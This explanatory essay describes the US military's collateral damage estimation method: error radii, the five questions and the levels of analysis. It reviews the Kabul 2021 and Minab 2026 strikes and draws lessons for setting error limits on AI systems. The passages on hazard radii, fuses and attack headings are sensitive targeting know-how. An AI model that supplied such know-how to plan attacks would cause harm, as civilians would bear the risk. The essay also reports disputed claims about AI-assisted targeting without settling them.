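# How military collateral damage estimation can inform error limits for autonomous systems

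## What collateral damage estimation is and how it bears on AI risk thresholds

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the prediction, before an attack, of the unintended harm a weapon will do to civilians and civilian property. Analysts estimate how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint, how far its blast and fragments will carry, and who is likely to be within that distance. A commander then compares their estimate with a limit higher authorities set beforehand. The US military developed the best-known version of the procedure, and several allied forces have adopted it or built very similar ones. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release is a similar problem, because someone must set a limit on harm before knowing how much will occur.

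### How attacks harm people nobody aimed at

A weapon can miss because its guidance system steers it slightly wide, or because an aircraft releases an unguided bomb from slightly the wrong place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the fullest public text of the US procedure, classifies both as "delivery error". Target location error is a separate problem in which the recorded coordinates are wrong, so the bomb lands exactly where the crew sent it but beside the target. A target vehicle may also drive on while the weapon is in the air. Even a direct hit can harm people nearby, because blast, fragments and falling masonry reach well past the object the bomb destroys. The legal term for harm that an attack on a military target does to civilians or civilian objects is "incidental harm", though soldiers mostly call it "collateral damage".

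Bombing has become far more accurate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, by the 1991 Gulf War one stealth aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could do what would have taken 1,000 sorties in the Second World War, or 30 in Vietnam. Bombing still endangers civilians and their buildings, because armed forces now fight more often in towns. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE, gives the move to urban fighting as a reason for estimating harm in advance.

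Incidental harm is not unlawful in itself. Under the rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known at the time, and the actual result matters only as evidence of whether the attacker's expectation was reasonable. The rule sets no numerical limit. Writers in Just Security who have served in military operations call the judgement highly subjective, because civilian harm and military gain have no common unit. They think the duty to take feasible precautions, such as choosing a smaller weapon, protects civilians better in practice. Those precautions come before the question of proportionality arises.

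### Two weapons with the same average error

An error distribution describes how often errors of each size occur. A single average leaves out most of this information. Each row below gives invented miss distances for ten bombs.

| System | Ten misses, in metres | Mean | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 35 | 5 | 3 | 35 |

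The mean is the total divided by ten, and it is the same for both systems. The 90th percentile is the distance that nine in ten bombs stay within, and B looks twice as good as A by that measure. The last bomb in B's row is its tail, the rare outcome far worse than the typical one.

Now suppose that each bomb injures people up to 10 metres from where it lands, and that a family lives 30 metres from the aimpoint. System A cannot hurt them, because its worst miss is 6 metres and so injures nobody more than 16 metres from the aimpoint. System B can hurt them if its 35-metre miss lands in their direction. If the family instead lives 14 metres from the aimpoint, only System A can hurt them. Most of its ordinary misses could reach them, while B's nine accurate bombs fall too short and its 35-metre miss lands too far away.

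To tell which system is more dangerous, an analyst has to know where the people are as well as how the errors are distributed. The choice of summary figure also matters. The US procedure measures delivery error by the radius within which 90 percent of munitions should land, which does not limit how far off the other 10 percent can land.

### From wartime practice to a written procedure

Commanders worried about collateral damage well before the current rules existed. Short's *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* looks back on the 1999 Kosovo campaign and names collateral damage, targeting and coalition warfare as the three issues that most concerned him.

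By 2007 the US military had a manual on estimating damage and casualties from conventional weapons, and a separate instruction on places its forces must not strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined the two. It also recognised the qualifications of analysts trained since 30 December 2005, so formal training in the method predates the document. Lieutenant General Stanley McChrystal signed the document in February 2009 and that July, as commander of the international force in Afghanistan, ordered troops to limit air strikes on residential compounds.

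Revisions followed in 2012 and December 2015, the latter drawing on operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against the Islamic State. The 2015 text is no longer in force. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cites version C, dated April 2018. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), which governs how the US military trains its analysts, cites version E, dated 31 July 2024. The 2015 text therefore shows how the procedure worked then, and details may have changed since.

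The US services, two regional commands, a NATO centre in England, and schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands all teach from the same syllabus, which gives a fair idea of who uses the method. The course takes five days, and students must score at least 80 percent on each of two examinations. France has its own doctrinal text, but CICDE describes the French method as "totally interoperable" with the American and NATO one. *Compilation of Military Policy and Practice*, Bagshaw's survey for the United Nations humanitarian office, reports that the EU's Military Committee stressed the importance of collateral damage estimates in a February 2016 concept for EU-led operations. It also reports that the African Union mission in Somalia adopted a policy of using an estimation tool before firing mortars and similar weapons. These written policies don't show how often troops in the field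 made the estimates.

### The five questions

In its simplest form the US procedure is a list of questions that someone must answer before any attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put them, in the 2015 text, roughly as follows:

1. Has someone positively identified the target, that is, determined that the object of the attack is the intended one?
2. Are there civilians, human shields, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
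3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) send the decision to a higher commander?

Estimating casualties comes fourth in this process. Most of the work goes into changing the attack until no civilians remain inside the area at risk. Analysts do this through five levels of increasingly detailed analysis, each with its own limit on risk. The Just Security article gives examples of these changes. A delayed fuse lets the bomb explode inside the building, so the walls absorb some of the fragments, and a different direction of approach throws more of the blast away from a neighbouring house. If civilians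 are still at risk after these changes, the analyst estimates the number of casualties, which helps determine who may approve the strike.

In the Joint Staff's November 2009 briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), the first question was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", where PID stands for positive identification. The 2012 instruction, as Bagshaw reproduces it, kept those words. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs changed the question to whether identification "has been established", and explained that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst checks that somebody else has done it, and the process stops if nobody has. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the figure produced at the fourth question assumes the target has been correctly identified.

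The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the values in a collateral damage estimate as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They list other considerations that may outweigh the estimate, including the aims of the operation and the danger to friendly troops. CICDE states that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits a strike. It informs the person who decides whether to strike.

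### What outsiders can read

The public can read much of the method but very little of the data. The Joint Chiefs marked the 2015 instruction as not approved for public release, but a Defense Department website now hosts a copy. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, obtained and published the 2009 version and the briefing. Together, these documents contain the definitions, the order of the steps and the worksheets.

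In 2015, the tables that give each weapon's hazard distance were behind a password on the military's secret network, and the qualification course still requires a secret clearance. French doctrine is public but leaves the distances blank for higher authorities to fill in "accordingly with the strategic choices". The precise conditions in McChrystal's 2009 directive are also classified.

This limits what outsiders can learn from the practice. A reader can copy the steps but cannot check from these texts whether the radii are right or how often the estimates are wrong. The Just Security article quotes Human Rights Watch calling the method the military's "best means of minimizing civilian casualties", which may well be true even if the estimates have large errors.

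### What a threshold for an AI system could borrow

A pre-deployment risk threshold for an AI system is a stated limit on the probability or amount of harm, which the system must meet before anyone uses it. AI companies' safety frameworks contain related limits. For example, a hospital might refuse a program that recommends drug doses unless testing shows fewer than one dangerous overdose in 100,000 prescriptions. The limit specifies dangerous overdoses because an error rate alone doesn't show how severe the errors are. Two programs may each get one dose in a thousand wrong, but if the first is off by a rounding error and the second by a factor of ten, only the second is likely to kill a patient.

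Whether collateral damage estimation, a practice developed for bombs, can help set an error limit for AI depends on which AI systems are meant, and it is easy to switch between the two groups without noticing.

CDE is more than an analogy for weapons and targeting software that contain AI, because the law of armed conflict still applies and the five questions still need answers. The difficulty is fitting the AI component into the existing procedure. The 2015 method describes error as a distance on the ground, which works well enough for a guidance system. But software that proposes targets affects the answer to the first question, which the analyst takes as given. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also did not require a formal estimate for ground weapons that fire directly at a target, such as tank cannon and heavy machine guns, so a machine gun controlled by software would presumably have been exempt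 too.

For civilian AI systems, such as those that recommend drug doses or drive cars, the comparison is only an analogy. The order of the questions might carry over, since it makes sense to look for a safer way to use a system before asking how many people it will hurt. The separation of roles might also carry over. In France, the defence staff sets the acceptable probability of injury, and the analyst works to that figure. A developer that both measures its system's risk and decides how much risk is tolerable has no such separation.

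The military's numerical limits should not be applied to civilian autonomous systems. The Joint Chiefs rule out using the method for live-fire training because its assumptions "accept a greater level of risk than acceptable for training". Limits too loose for an army's own exercises are no guide to how much risk a hospital or a car maker may impose on the public. The proportionality rule also transfers poorly, because it weighs harm against military advantage, which has no equivalent in a civilian product.

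A damage estimate concerns one strike at one place. The 2015 text calls such estimates "perishable" and requires that the commander be told of the added risk if the analyst has no imagery less than 90 days old. A threshold that a developer sets before releasing an AI system has to cover every later use, including uses in places and conditions the developer may never have seen. It also has to account for the number of uses. A commander might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a bystander in a single strike, but the same chance repeated over a million uses of an AI system would result in about a thousand deaths.

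## Deciding which errors the threshold covers

A developer can meet a strict limit on harm and still cause much more harm than the limit allows, because it covers only the errors that somebody counts. Whoever sets a risk threshold therefore has to decide which errors to count before choosing a number. The US military had to make the same decision for its damage estimates, and the 2015 instruction lists much of what those estimates omit.

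### What the 2015 method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff combined a weapon's likely miss distance with the reach of its effects to set a radius around the target, and treated the risk to anyone outside that radius as acceptable. The table lists the main things this calculation left out.

| Left out | Reason in the text | What commanders had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, and changes of tactics by the crew | None beyond the assumption that weapons work as designed | Nothing specific |
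| Passing cars and people walking down the street | Nobody can predict their presence with reasonable certainty | A study of local routines, to find places where civilians gather |
| Secondary explosions, such as stored ammunition going off | Nobody can consistently measure or predict them | Advice to keep the extra risk in mind |
| Tank cannon, machine guns, and most aircraft guns and rockets | The danger comes from where the rounds scatter, and not from the explosive effects of the warhead | The general principles of the law of war |
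| Cluster munitions, after the third of the five levels of analysis | A greater risk of unexploded bomblets, and few ways to reduce the harm | Analysis at the first three levels only |
| Unguided rocket-assisted shells, after the third level | Much larger errors in flight, and more risk in towns | Analysis at the first three levels only |

The method counted unknown passers-by as zero, and some of these reasons for doing so are better than others. Nobody can say whether a particular cyclist will pass a particular building at the moment of impact, but an analyst could estimate how many people use the street at noon, much as traffic engineers do. Over many strikes, that estimate would be fairly reliable.

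The reason for leaving out guns is odd, since the scatter of their rounds is itself an error distribution. The Joint Chiefs seem to have designed the method around explosive warheads and excluded weapons that did not fit it.

Malfunctions are harder to cover because a guided bomb with a jammed fin could land far outside any normal radius. A radius large enough to contain every such failure would rule out most strikes in towns. That is a fair reason to leave malfunctions out of the radius, but not out of the casualty estimate, where an analyst could add a small number of expected deaths based on each weapon's failure rate.

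The method has two other gaps. At the fourth level, analysts limited damage to nearby buildings because falling masonry and debris cause most indoor injuries. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that the effects of debris thrown out by the blast "have not been characterized", although operations had shown that this debris was a significant hazard. They also based the tables on rolling ground with soft soil, and warned that the dangerous distance could be significantly greater on flat, open ground.

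The later levels of collateral damage estimation let an analyst use finer evidence to argue that the area at risk was smaller than it first appeared. Weapons with poorly understood errors, such as cluster munitions, did not get this benefit. This exclusion is the most useful idea here for someone writing a threshold. An AI developer could apply the same rule by refusing to relax a restriction wherever its measurements are weak.

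### The error behind most incidents

The most important omission is target misidentification. In a footnote to the first of the five questions, on positive identification, the Joint Chiefs wrote that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification", citing feedback from operations.

If a crew attacks the wrong house, the analyst may still have predicted the blast and fragments perfectly, so no radius can measure the mistake. Target location error does not cover it either, because that measure assumes that the thing at the true position is a target.

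Misidentification also makes the casualty estimate wrong. Under the 2015 method, analysts counted civilians in the area around the target, but they estimated how many were inside it mainly when it had a known civilian use as well as a military one. If someone mistakenly records a family's home as a command post, the estimate omits the family.

The footnote is weak evidence because it contains no figures or dates and refers to incidents, which may not be the same as deaths. It could even reflect the method's success, since if analysts have already prevented most of the harm from blast and fragments, other causes will account for most of what remains. Even then, a more accurate radius would prevent few further incidents.

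The Joint Chiefs called identifying the target the first and most important step of the initial analysis, and required it when planners develop a target and again before the attack. But they controlled identification only through procedure, while they set numerical limits on injuries from fragments and on damage to buildings. An analyst could therefore report that a strike was within every limit without anyone having estimated the chance that the target was wrong.

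### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces had followed a car for hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for the local branch of the Islamic State, but he worked for an American aid organisation. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the United States called the strike a "tragic mistake" and groups it with a US strike on an Afghan medical facility in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

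The missile hit the car, so better guidance would have saved nobody. A smaller warhead might have spared some of the children, but it would still have killed an innocent driver.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International satellite analysis which found that the school building was once inside the base's perimeter. A wall between the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

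Counts of the dead differ. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under twelve. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, Airwars, a conflict research group that records victims by name and age, confirms that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed.

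Press accounts agree that the underlying mistake was relying on old data. In March, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported the military investigation's preliminary finding that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times (2026) added that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China. If these accounts are right, the missile probably hit the coordinates it was given.

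*US Struck Iranian Girls' School After Commanders Ignored Warnings of Outdated Intelligence* (Yuan, 2026), written in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, summarises a later CNN investigation. The investigation suggests that senior commanders disregarded, for expediency, warnings in both of the military's target databases that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Three people familiar with the events described heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to produce targets quickly. Analysts updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and had not reached many of the others when the war began. Some of the records they had not updated were about ten years old.

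Better information existed. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school had its own website. According to Yuan, a satellite image from December 2025 showed what appeared to be people playing in the schoolyard. It isn't clear whether anyone planning the strike had seen it. Any image from that December would still have met the 2015 instruction's 90-day limit on 28 February, so a check on the imagery's age alone could have passed without anyone looking at the image and comparing it with the record.

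The no-strike list may not have been an independent safeguard either. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for data on schools, religious sites and similar places that forces must not strike. They also required commands to keep their no-strike lists in the Modernized Integrated Database, one of the two target databases in CNN's report. If that arrangement still held in 2026, planners who checked the target against the no-strike list were using data from the same agency and database that had supplied the error.

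The official account is incomplete. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* recounts that President Trump first blamed Iran, then expressed uncertainty, and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. Central Command received the results of an independent investigation in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls in Congress to publish the findings. That month, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that is normally part of such an inquiry. Airwars noted that five months after the attack, the Department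 of Defense had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings. Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, and different news organisations may have spoken to the same ones.

Whether AI contributed to the school strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Maven Smart System, a military program that combines intelligence data, helped identify priority targets and choose weapons during the campaign. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, and that Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven, does not directly create targets. *Humans — not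 AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blame humans for the mistake. No official finding made public so far has settled the question.

The evidence for human error is stronger, since an old record and a rushed review are enough to explain the strike. The software may still have contributed, because a program that ranks targets from an outdated database can repeat the database's mistakes and produce targets faster than people can recheck them. Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible, and whether the fault lay with people or software, its leaders decided how much checking to require. Testing Maven's software on accurate records to see whether it met a threshold would not have revealed this error.

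### An error budget

An error budget lists each source of harm and how much harm it is expected to cause, so that whoever sets a limit can see which sources matter most. As an invented example, suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes. In 2 percent of them, it attacks the wrong target and kills an average of five civilians. In 0.5 percent of the other 980, it attacks the right target but kills two people nearby.

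The expected number of deaths is N × [w × D + (1 − w) × c × d], where N is the number of strikes, w is the probability that a strike's target is wrong, and D is the number of deaths when it is. When the target is right, c is the probability that the strike harms bystanders, and d is the number of deaths when it does. Wrong targets account for 1,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 100 expected deaths, and harm around correct targets accounts for 980 × 0.005 × 2 = 9.8.

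| Scenario | Deaths from wrong targets | Deaths around correct targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 9.8 | 109.8 |
| Halve the risk around correct targets | 100 | 4.9 | 104.9 |
| Halve the rate of wrong targets | 50 | 9.9 | 59.9 |

A radius calculation covers only deaths around correct targets. Halving the risk of those deaths would take considerable work on guidance, fuses and warheads and would reduce the total by less than 5 percent, while halving the rate of wrong targets would reduce it by about 45 percent.

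Suppose the rules allow an average of 0.02 civilian deaths per strike, and analysts count only the harm around correct targets. They would find an average of about 0.01 and report that the campaign was at half its limit. The true average would be 0.11, more than five times the limit.

These results depend on the rate of wrong targets, which is the number armies are least likely to know. With the other figures unchanged, the two sources of harm would be equal if about 0.2 percent of strikes hit the wrong target. Below that rate, improving the radius would be the better investment. A force that has never measured its rate of misidentification cannot tell whether it is above or below 0.2 percent. The average of five deaths also does not reflect the worst cases, since one strike like the one on Minab would kill more people than all 1,000 strikes in the example.

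### Drawing up the list for an AI system

The same exercise works for a civilian system, such as the hospital program that recommends drug doses. Its limit is one dangerous overdose in 100,000 prescriptions, or 10 per million. The developer tests the program by comparing its recommendations with those of experienced pharmacists. That test covers only one way of causing an overdose, so the people setting the threshold have to list the others. The figures below are again invented.

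| How the overdose happens | Does the test measure it? | How the threshold handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The program recommends too much for the patient described in the record | Yes | The test result counts directly |
| The record contains an old weight, or belongs to someone else | No, because the test records are accurate | Staff weigh the patient again, with an allowance of 4 per million for what they miss |
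| A nurse misreads the units on the screen | No | An allowance of 1 per million |
| The doctor asks about a drug that the testers did not include | No | The program refuses to answer |

The two allowances use up 5 of the 10 overdoses permitted per million, so the program itself must stay below 5 per million, or one in 200,000, in the test.

Leaving an error out of the budget is the same as entering it as zero, which is usually a worse guess than an estimated allowance. A developer therefore has a weak case for objecting that allowances are partly guesswork and should not make its standard stricter. The more serious problem is that a developer choosing its own allowances has every reason to choose small ones. Someone else should set them, preferably from records of past incidents, and they should start high until evidence justifies a reduction. If nobody has any basis for a number, a control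 such as refusing to answer is safer than an allowance.

Controls need the same scepticism. Suppose that outdated or mistaken records would cause 10 dangerous overdoses per million if nobody checked them, and that weighing the patient again would catch 90 percent of these, leaving 1 per million on paper. If staff skip the weighing a third of the time because the ward is busy, the check catches only 60 percent and leaves 4 per million, which is the allowance in the table. The warnings in the target databases before Minab were a control of this kind, and CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed them when time was short. Human approval can fail in a similar way. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that ensuring human control over AI-enabled decisions may not be enough.

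A control is also more useful if it draws on information separate from what it checks. Weighing the patient can reveal an error in the recorded weight, but a second copy of the record would contain the same error.

Each item on the list needs someone responsible for it. The 2015 US procedure made nobody responsible for estimating the chance of a wrong target. A hospital could easily end up with a similar gap if the developer tests the program and the hospital maintains the records, but nobody measures how often the program and records together produce a dangerous dose.

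This procedure suits systems with a narrow purpose, because people who know the work can list most of the ways such a system goes wrong. The list for a general-purpose chatbot will always be incomplete, since users keep finding new things to do with it. Its developer can still set limits for particular harms it knows how to test for, but shouldn't present them as a limit on the chatbot's total harm.

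## Measuring miss distance and drawing the hazard area

An error budget requires measurements, and in 2015 the US method included them for the weapon's delivery error and the error in the target's coordinates (target location error). Analysts used both to draw the area where they looked for civilians.

### Combining two errors

CE90, short for "circular error 90", is the radius around the aimpoint within which analysts expect 90 percent of munitions to land. TLE90, the equivalent for target location error, is the radius around the recorded coordinates within which the true target lies 90 percent of the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined TLE90 only along the ground in 2009 but had added height by 2015. Height matters because bombs usually arrive at a slant. If the recorded height is too low, the bomb is aimed at a point underground and hits the surface short of the target.

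Total error, or TE90, is the square root of the sum of the squares:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If CE90 is 8 metres and TLE90 is 6 metres, the total is √(64 + 36) = 10 metres. Adding them to get 14 metres would be right only if both errors always pushed the bomb in the same direction. A bomb that lands 8 metres north of coordinates that are 6 metres too far south misses the target by 2 metres. If the two errors are at right angles, the miss is 10 metres, by Pythagoras's theorem. When the errors are independent, meaning that the size and direction of one have nothing to do with the other, the cases where they offset each other balance the cases where they add up over many strikes. The average squared miss is then the sum of the two average squared errors. For 90 percent radii, the rule is exact if both errors follow a circular normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and approximate if they don't.

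Errors with a common cause are not independent. An observer who misjudges distances across a valley might record the target too far away and then correct the gunners' shells too far as well. For normal errors, a correlation of ρ between the two adds 2 × ρ × CE90 × TLE90 under the square root. With ρ at 0.5, the total in the example rises from 10 metres to 12.2. A common cause can also make errors cancel, as when a satellite-guided bomb and the receiver that recorded the target's position are both off by the same amount in the same direction.

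Squaring makes the larger error count for more. Halving CE90 from 8 metres to 4 would cut the total from 10 metres to 7.2, while halving TLE90 from 6 to 3 would cut it only to 8.5. For artillery, the larger error may be in the coordinates. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs used one total error for precise coordinates and another, based on accuracies seen in operations, for fire that an observer adjusts. The 2015 text still warned of a "significant increase" in target location error when observers adjust the fire.

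### What the 90 percent radius implies about other misses

CE90 gives only one point on the error distribution, so estimating the rest requires assuming a shape. This is usually the circular normal distribution, in which impacts cluster around the aimpoint and thin out equally in all directions. If s is the standard deviation along any one direction, such as north to south, the radius that contains a share p of the impacts is s × √(−2 ln(1 − p)).

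| Share of impacts | Radius | Radius when the 90 percent figure is 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.18s | 5.5 metres |
| 90 percent | 2.15s | 10 metres |
| 99 percent | 3.03s | 14.1 metres |

On this assumption, the circle that contains 99 percent of impacts has a radius only 41 percent longer than the circle that contains 90 percent. Real weapons may miss by much more than this in their worst 10 percent of impacts.

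The pattern isn't always round, either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that unguided bombs and shells miss long or short much more than they miss sideways. A circle that holds 90 percent of an oval pattern is wider than necessary at the sides, and most of the misses outside it fall long or short. This is one reason the direction of attack matters so much for unguided weapons.

### From total error to an area on the map

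The radius around the target, officially called the collateral effects radius, combines total error with the reach of the weapon's dominant hazard, usually fragments. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the underlying data came from physics-based computer models, supported by weapons tests and combat observations.

The public text doesn't give the formula for combining the two parts, but adding them is the natural reading. If total error is 10 metres and the fragments are dangerous out to 60 metres, the radius is 70 metres. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares would be a mistake, because the fragments fly in every direction, including towards whoever is nearest to the bomb. Their reach can't cancel the miss as another error might.

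Analysts draw the collateral hazard area by applying the radius to the target. Around a single aimpoint, a 70-metre radius covers about 1.5 hectares. If planners haven't yet chosen an aimpoint, analysts measure from the outline of the target, and the same radius around a building 100 metres by 50 covers about 4.1 hectares. For a moving vehicle, they could instead measure the radius from the houses along the expected route, which shows the stretches of road where a strike would endanger somebody. The tables assumed that a guided weapon would be nearly as accurate against a moving target as against a fixed one, although the Joint Chiefs told analysts to leave extra room for the target's speed and the weapon's time in flight.

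Analysts looked for anything civilian inside the area. They had to count even small buildings, except those that were clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If the nearest civilian object was at or beyond the radius, the estimate was "low". If it was closer, the estimate was "high", and the analyst went on to the next level.

### Levels 1 to 4

Each level used a smaller radius than the one before, and a low result came with tighter conditions on the attack. The radii in the table are invented, because the real ones are secret.

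| Level | What the radius covers | Invented radius | What a low result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory | 500 metres | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | The guided weapon with the largest radius | 300 metres | Any guided weapon of that type |
| 3, exploding at the surface | One particular warhead | 200 metres | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
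| 3, exploding underground or inside the target | The same warhead with a delay fuse | 80 metres | That warhead, with the delay fuse |
| 4 | The same warhead and fuse against one type of building | 30 metres | That warhead, with the delay fuse |

Suppose the nearest civilian object is a brick house 50 metres from the aimpoint. The estimate is high at Levels 1, 2 and 3, even with the delay fuse. It becomes low at Level 4, because a brick house can withstand the blast beyond 30 metres. As far as the estimate is concerned, the strike can go ahead, but only with a guided bomb, the delay fuse, and either that warhead or one with a smaller radius. Between Level 1 and Level 4, the radius shrinks from 500 metres to 30, which reduces the area around the aimpoint by a factor of nearly 280.

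If an open-air market stood in place of the house, Level 4 would not help, because it assumes that people are inside buildings that protect them. With the market inside the 80-metre radius, the case would go to Level 5, where analysts estimate the number of casualties. Cases also go to Level 5 after a high result at Level 4 or some findings at Level 1, such as that civilians also use the target.

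The Joint Chiefs of Staff called Level 1 the most important and complex step because planners did not only draw the largest circle but also confirmed that someone had identified the target, checked the rules of engagement, and looked for chemical plants or dams that the attack might break open. Level 2 applied only to guided weapons, so planners who intended to use unguided bombs or artillery went straight from Level 1 to Level 3. The 2009 version of the method had also checked unguided weapons at Level 2 against a minimum target size, but the 2015 revision dropped that test.

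The meaning of a low result depended on the level. For a guided weapon, the Joint Chiefs described the probability of collateral damage as "very low" at Level 2, but a low result at Level 4 as a "slightly elevated risk". A commander who heard only "low" would miss this difference, so the analyst also had to report the level.

### Shrinking the area, and what it costs

A delay fuse makes a bomb explode underground, which contains most of the fragments but still throws earth and rubble out of the crater. The Level 3 radius for a buried bomb is therefore greater than zero, to cover this debris.

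A fuse that sets off the shell in the air weakens the blast against buildings and makes the shell less likely to break through a roof, but it spreads the fragments more efficiently over anyone standing outside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended it for artillery at Level 4 because they assumed that civilians would have taken cover indoors. If civilians are outside instead, the fuse increases the danger to them.

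The direction of attack matters because testing showed that most lethal fragments and debris fly forward, into the half of the circle the weapon is travelling towards. An analyst could recommend a heading that sent them away from a house, but was supposed to give the crew a range of headings at least 30 degrees wide. Planners could also move the aimpoint to the side of a large target farthest from the house. The Joint Chiefs suggested considering this between Levels 4 and 5.

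Each restriction limits how the crew can attack. A buried bomb may fail to destroy the target, and a fixed heading may take the aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs required commanders to balance the risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces. If air defences made the recommended heading impractical, the commander's policies and the rules of engagement determined whether to disregard the recommendation, choose another weapon or call off the strike.

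### What the two limits mean

For Levels 1 to 3, the limit was a less than 10 percent chance that a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling ground would suffer a serious wound. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote "serious/lethal wounds". The shorter 2015 wording presumably still covers deaths, since a fatal wound is a serious one.

For Level 4, the limit was less than 1 percent "fractional structural damage" to civilian buildings from the blast. This can't be compared with the limit for the earlier levels, which is ten times higher, because the two numbers measure different things. Level 4 uses damage to walls as a stand-in for injuries, on the assumption that a building that stays intact protects the people inside.

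The assumption is reasonable for a family in an inner room. It is weaker for someone at a window, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that protection from fragments varies with the walls and openings. It fails for passers-by in the street. The method left them out, although analysts had to count people at predictable gatherings such as a parade or a football match.

The 2015 text also words the Level 4 limit in two ways, once as less than 1 percent fractional structural damage and twice as less than a 1 percent probability of such damage. For a block with 150 rooms, a limit on the amount of damage would allow every strike to wreck one room. If the limit is on the probability, more than 99 strikes in 100 must leave the block undamaged, but the rare exception could bring it down. The people who calculated the tables must have known which they meant. Anyone writing a limit for an AI system should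 word it so that it can be read in only one way.

### Twenty people at the boundary

A 10 percent limit on each person's risk of serious injury can still allow a high chance that someone in a group is seriously injured. Suppose 20 people are waiting at a known outdoor market exactly at the edge of the Level 3 radius, each with the full 10 percent risk. Because the distance equals the radius, the estimate is low. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 escape serious injury is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one is seriously injured is therefore about 88 percent, and the expected number of people seriously injured is two.

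Their outcomes wouldn't really be independent, because one bomb landing closer than usual endangers them all. This dependence makes it more likely that nobody is hurt and also more likely that many are, but the expected number hurt is still two.

The limit applies to each person separately, regardless of how many people are present. Analysts compared the radius with the distance to the nearest civilian object, so a market with 20 people and a shed with one gave the same result at the same distance. They considered the number of people only at Level 5, and a case rated low at an earlier level never got that far. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing made this worse with a chart that marked casualties "NO" for Levels 1 to 4 and "YES" for Level 5, although the calculation behind Levels 1 to 4 allowed a risk of up to 10 percent per person.

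In the method's defence, analysts rarely worked with the true radius. Bagshaw's summary of the 2012 instruction describes the result as a "conservative characterization" of the risk, and several choices in the 2015 text support that description:

- The tables rounded each radius up.
- For each guided warhead, they used the total error of the least accurate guidance system.
- For cluster weapons, they used the widest pattern in which the bomblets might scatter.
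- The person in the calculation stands upright in the open, while a real one might be lying down or behind a wall.

Other choices were less cautious. For unguided bombs, the tables used the average error for each type of aircraft rather than the worst. When an analyst could not tell what a building was made of, the Level 4 table gave an average radius, which would be too short for a flimsy house.

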